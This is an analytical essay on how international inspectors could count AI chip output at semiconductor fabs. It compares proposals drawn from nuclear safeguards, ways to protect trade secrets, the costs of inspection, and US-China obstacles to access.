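Physical analysis could help establish how large the imported stock was. Suppose Huawei declares that it has a million Ascend processors and that 400,000 of them contain TSMC dies. Inspectors could choose 100 processors at random and have a laboratory identify who made the dies. If about 40 contained TSMC dies, the declaration would be plausible. If only 15 did, SMIC would probably have made the dies in about 850,000 processors instead of the 600,000 implied by the declaration. Inspectors would then have to go back to SMIC's production records to look for the missing wafers.

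## Proposed fab inspections, trade secrets and cost

Few proposals to inspect fabs explain how inspectors would count the output. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, wrote that counting the world's most advanced AI chips by monitoring production lines "may be relatively straightforward". Shavit suggested filming key machines continuously and having an international group of monitors require the same measures at every new fab. Later proposals list more measures but add little about counting.

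### How detailed the proposals are

Baker gives the fullest list, covering three ways a country might make chips secretly:

- A fab declares its machines but understates what they produce. Inspectors would fit counters to the machines, check the fab's purchases and monitor its exits.
- A declared fab contains undeclared machines. Inspectors would search for them, compare the building with its declared design to find hidden rooms, and watch for machine parts arriving.
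- The whole fab is undeclared. Governments would use satellites, suppliers' sales records and visits to suspect sites.

Baker presents this as an illustration of what nuclear methods could do and labels it "not a policy suggestion". Baker thinks a combination of machine counters, searches for undeclared machines, random checks on declared chips and a waiting period before disposal could detect any attempted violation at least 90 per cent of the time, but doesn't show a calculation for that figure. Machine counters record wafers rather than working dies, so an operator who understated die yield by five percentage points would pass that check.

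*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes fab inspections among its ten methods. Inspectors would estimate an upper limit on a plant's output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. They would also examine a sample of chips, perhaps partway through production. The limit would be easy to calculate but very loose. The example fab needs 15 scanners to start 20,000 wafers a month, at the earlier rate of 1,350 per scanner. If inspectors misjudged the scanners' speed by 10 per cent, their limit would be wrong by about 24,000 wafers a year, nearly four trial quantities.

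Scher and Thiergart rate the inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible and achievable in under a year. Their proposal includes cameras, employee interviews, inventory audits and a chain of custody in which companies document every transfer of components. They are optimistic partly because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. But they leave the details of tracking production to future work, so their estimate probably covers only the time needed to get inspectors and cameras into a fab. Designing an account that the inspectors could balance might take longer.

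The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes furthest in legal terms. It would require monitoring of processors and memory from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant whose production the treaty's technical body could not track would have to stop making AI chips until tracking was possible. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual production at enough to replace old chips but not to build a large reserve.

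The power to halt production would give operators a strong reason to cooperate, because they would lose output if they obstructed the count. But Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an annex they haven't written. Somebody would still have to decide how large a discrepancy makes tracking inadequate.

The draft also treats broken and surplus AI chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. That rule would suit a fab's reject store if it covered dies that fail their first test. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips partly by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, but this would be less useful at a fab because a processor gets its memory only at the packaging plant. Some of Huawei's newest processors don't need this kind of memory.

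*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 IAEA tools for use with AI. One is the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of material that a nuclear plant submits for its material balance. Krawec rates the listing's feasibility for AI as low because no international body has the power to require such lists from AI companies. Krawec's proposed equivalent covers chips, memory and other hardware in data centres, not wafers in a fab.

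None of these five proposals works out a wafer balance. A negotiator who wanted to use such a balance would still have to define the balance areas, write rules for scrap and test wafers, and choose a way to check yield.

Other papers mainly suggest further uses for a count. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a register of fabs and random inspections to look for unregistered AI chips on their production lines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a registry in which fabs would declare their production volumes, chip specifications and sales. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists a maximum number of chips, a ban on unapproved designs and the verified closure of particular fabs. Closure would be the easiest of these to check, because a closed fab should not start any wafers.

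### What a fab would want to hide

Information about a fab's yield is valuable to its competitors and customers. A wafer costs about the same to process whether 20 or 40 per cent of its dies work, so each good die costs twice as much at the lower yield. A customer who knew the yield could bargain over the price, and a competitor could estimate the fab's profit. Order records are also sensitive because they can reveal a customer's new product well before its launch, since a chip takes months to make.

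Process recipes are probably the most closely guarded secret, but inspectors can count wafer starts, finished wafers and scrap without knowing the temperatures or gas mixtures used. Checking machine logs, which could expose hidden wafers, is more intrusive because the logs may show the order and length of the steps. Checking yield is more intrusive still, since inspectors would need test results for individual dies.

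States had similar worries about nuclear inspections. Baker reports that countries with a technical lead in an industry seemed especially concerned about industrial espionage, and that Japan pressed for particularly strict secrecy rules for inspectors. According to a 1998 IAEA history that Baker quotes, there had been no substantiated case of improper disclosure of safeguards information since 1970. That is a good record, but the agency was judging itself and might have missed successful spying. A fab's secrets would also tempt more buyers than a nuclear plant's, since any competing chip maker could use them.

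A Chinese fab under American sanctions would have to worry about American officials as well as competitors. Inspectors looking for hidden wafers would want records of who supplied its blanks, chemicals and machine parts, and those records could expose companies evading export controls. Shipping records could identify military customers or front companies. American officials could then cut off the suppliers or add the customers to a sanctions list.

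The draft treaty gives both the United States and China a role in verification. The government that writes the export rules would therefore help inspect the fabs it was trying to restrict. The two sides could agree not to use inspection data for sanctions, but this would be hard to enforce, because an official who learned a supplier's name from an inspection could look for separate evidence and cite only that.

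Replacing suppliers' and customers' names with code numbers would be safer for the fab. Inspectors from a third country could hold the key, check the records at both ends of a delivery, and report only whether the quantities matched. This would work for suppliers that accepted inspections, but a supplier breaking export rules would have a strong reason to refuse them.

### Ways to limit what inspectors learn

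Nuclear inspectors already work under restrictions. As Baker describes, hosts escort them throughout a visit and examine their equipment on arrival. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host could put a soft cover over the warheads on an opened missile so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

Fabs could use four kinds of protection:

| Protection | How it might work in a fab | What it hides | What inspectors lose |
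|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Escorts, covered screens, closed rooms | Recipes and machine settings | Freedom to look anywhere |
| Information barrier | A sealed device examines a die and displays only an agreed answer | Chip designs and detailed test results | Details that might explain an odd result |
| Aggregated declaration | The fab reports one total for many products | Customers and the yield of each product | The ability to trace a gap to its source |
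| Cryptographic commitment | The fab fixes its records in advance and reveals only the entries inspectors choose | All the other entries | The ability to search the full records for patterns |

Managed access is the IAEA's term for letting inspectors into a place while shielding its sensitive parts. The Additional Protocol allows a state to request it to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still do their job. In a fab, a room closed to inspectors could contain wafers. The 1,500 hidden wafers in the earlier example would fit in a room with space for 60 pods. Inspectors could accept the closed room if they counted everything that entered or left it, as the IAEA does around some sensitive process steps.

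An information barrier could let inspectors check a die without seeing its layout. A sealed device might compare the die with a stored image and show a green light if the die is a declared AI processor. Both sides would need to trust the device, since the operator might fear that it was copying the design and the inspectors might fear that the operator had rigged it.

A barrier that showed only whether each die passed would also weaken the yield check, because it would hide a suspicious cluster of failures just below the required speed. It could instead report how many dies fell within, say, 5 per cent of that speed without revealing the speed itself. The two sides would have to agree on what the barrier reports before building it, and inspectors could not ask it for anything else when something looked wrong.

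Declarations that combine die counts across products can hide a large number of AI dies. Suppose the example fab divides its 20,000 wafers a month equally between large AI processors and the phone chips from the earlier yield comparison. It would make 320,000 good AI dies and about 3.7 million good phone dies. Understating the AI yield by five percentage points would hide 40,000 AI dies, enough for 20,000 processors, but lower the combined total by only 1 per cent. Combining wafer counts is much safer, because it doesn't conceal a change in one product's yield.

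Commitments like the published root proposed for TSMC's chip IDs could protect wafer records too. Inspectors can add some kinds of commitment together without opening them. The fab could commit to the number of wafers in each of its 800 lots and reveal only the sum, 20,000. It would also have to prove mathematically that no entry was negative, or a false lot of minus 500 wafers could conceal 500 real ones. Neither the commitments nor the proof would reveal a wafer that the operator had left out of the records.

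The IAEA has a simpler way of fixing records in advance, which Baker calls a mailbox declaration. An operator submits its records before knowing whether inspectors will come, and inspectors on a random visit compare the entries with what they find. Baker suggests that sites storing AI chips could also hold them for a minimum period before shipping, to give inspectors time to find them. If the example fab held finished wafers for two days, it would have about 1,300 in storage at any time. The delay would be small compared with the three months that production takes.

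Protecting the wafer count would therefore hinder inspectors fairly little. They could read the full wafer list on a computer inside the fab, check it against the pods and take away only the totals and any discrepancies. Protecting the yield would hinder them much more, because they need yield data as evidence for the least certain figure in the account. An agreement could limit access to that data to a few named inspectors. Scher and Thiergart suggest something similar for checking chip designs, with a small group of experts from each country working under strong information security.

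### What inspections might cost

Baker makes three rough calculations comparing the cost of inspecting AI chips with the cost of IAEA inspections, and concludes that chip inspections would cost less or broadly the same, by which Baker means less than ten times as much. The calculations mostly concern chips in data centres, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions.

Baker first considers how many inspections would be needed. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020. Estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000, and TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern fabs. Even monthly visits to 80 fabs would add only 960 inspections a year.

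In a second calculation, Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year during physical inventories, assuming it visits 80 per cent of 700 facilities and checks 250 items at each. It also verifies about 25,000 seals. For AI, Baker assumes that a serious violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors must find among 2.5 billion. A 90 per cent chance of detection would then require 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year.

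The figure of 2.5 billion chips is deliberately pessimistic. It is more than 100 times the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. With the smaller number and a violation of 10,000 chips, inspectors would need only about 4,650 checks.

In a third calculation, Baker estimates the production lost to inspections. Nuclear power accounted for 0.4 per cent of the world economy, and if each plant loses two days a year, as Baker assumes, the loss is about 0.002 per cent of world output. For AI, Baker assumes that checking one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day and, as an extreme case, that AI chips account for all world output. The loss would then be about 0.006 per cent.

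These estimates assume that inspectors can check a fab's production without interrupting it, and Baker warns that costs could be much higher if they can't. If the example fab stopped for one day a month, it would lose 3.3 per cent of its output, six times the share Baker assumes for a nuclear plant. Counting while the line is running would avoid most of this loss.

Staff costs depend mainly on whether inspectors visit or stay. In the early 2020s, the IAEA's regular safeguards budget was around €150 million a year, and its inspectors spent roughly 14,000 days a year in the field. That works out at about €11,000 for each field day, including laboratories, equipment and office staff. A rough estimate for fabs at the same rate is:

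| Arrangement | Inspector-days a year at one fab | Cost at one fab | Cost at 20 fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five inspectors visit for four days a month | 240 | €2.6 million | €53 million |
| Six inspectors work at the exits every day | 2,190 | €24 million | €480 million |

The staffing levels are assumptions, and fab inspectors might need more expensive equipment or higher pay. Even so, monthly visits to 20 fabs would cost about a third of the IAEA's safeguards budget, while permanent teams at their exits would cost more than three times as much. Automatic wafer counters could reduce the staff needed.

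Neither figure is large for an industry that bought almost $49 billion of equipment in one quarter of 2026. Governments and companies are more likely to object to the loss of secrecy and control than to the cost.

### Who might let inspectors in

Reciprocal access would make inspections easier to accept. During the original negotiations over nuclear safeguards, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear-weapon states volunteered to accept IAEA safeguards at their own commercial plants. Baker reports that this was critical in easing those fears. A chip agreement could similarly cover both Intel's fabs in the United States and SMIC's in China.

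Reciprocity would be hardest to arrange in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI processors. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so even the legal terms of a Chinese inspector's visit would be contentious. TSMC would also have more technical secrets to lose than SMIC. But China would not accept an agreement that left out TSMC's fabs, since they are the main source of American companies' chips.

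China might also refuse because an accurate count would reveal how well American export controls were working. Beijing may benefit from the current uncertainty about its output. A low count would give American officials evidence that the controls were effective, while a high one might persuade them to tighten the controls.

China could find a cap on production even less acceptable if it preserved the American lead. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such pressure might persuade China to negotiate, but it could also give Chinese fabs another reason to hide their suppliers.

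Scher and colleagues also offer an incentive to join, since member countries could keep making and using AI chips under monitoring. Transfers of chip-making equipment would still need the governing council's unanimous approval, so China would not automatically get the machines it lacks. They acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist.

Nuclear inspections became more intrusive in stages. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only small reactors, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the agency's model inspection agreement came 13 years after its founding. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can strengthen later. A chip agreement might begin with wafer totals and counters at a few fabs, then add yield checks once both sides had experience. The early accounts would have a large gap, but inspectors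 could learn how often records disagree even when no one is cheating.

Negotiators should be careful about which compromises they copy from nuclear treaties. START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, let either side suspend almost the entire verification system while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. Inspectors could count the missiles again afterwards. A fab would keep making chips during a suspension, and a later count of its wafers would not show how many had already left.

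Public concern about AI has grown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. That doesn't necessarily mean the public would support foreign inspectors in fabs.

The year's most prominent calls for a slowdown have focused more on AI developers than on fabs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries coordinate, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Amodei asks governments to take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously, but the outline of the plan doesn't specify how to check chip production. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) discusses principles for AI legislation.

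*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated so that a future agreement would have fewer facilities to monitor. At a minimum, governments would allow chip-making equipment to spread only to places likely to accept verification. This might prevent new fabs elsewhere, but China already has 7 nm-class lines and a growing equipment industry. Further restrictions could slow the growth of both while making Chinese officials less willing to let inspectors count wafers.
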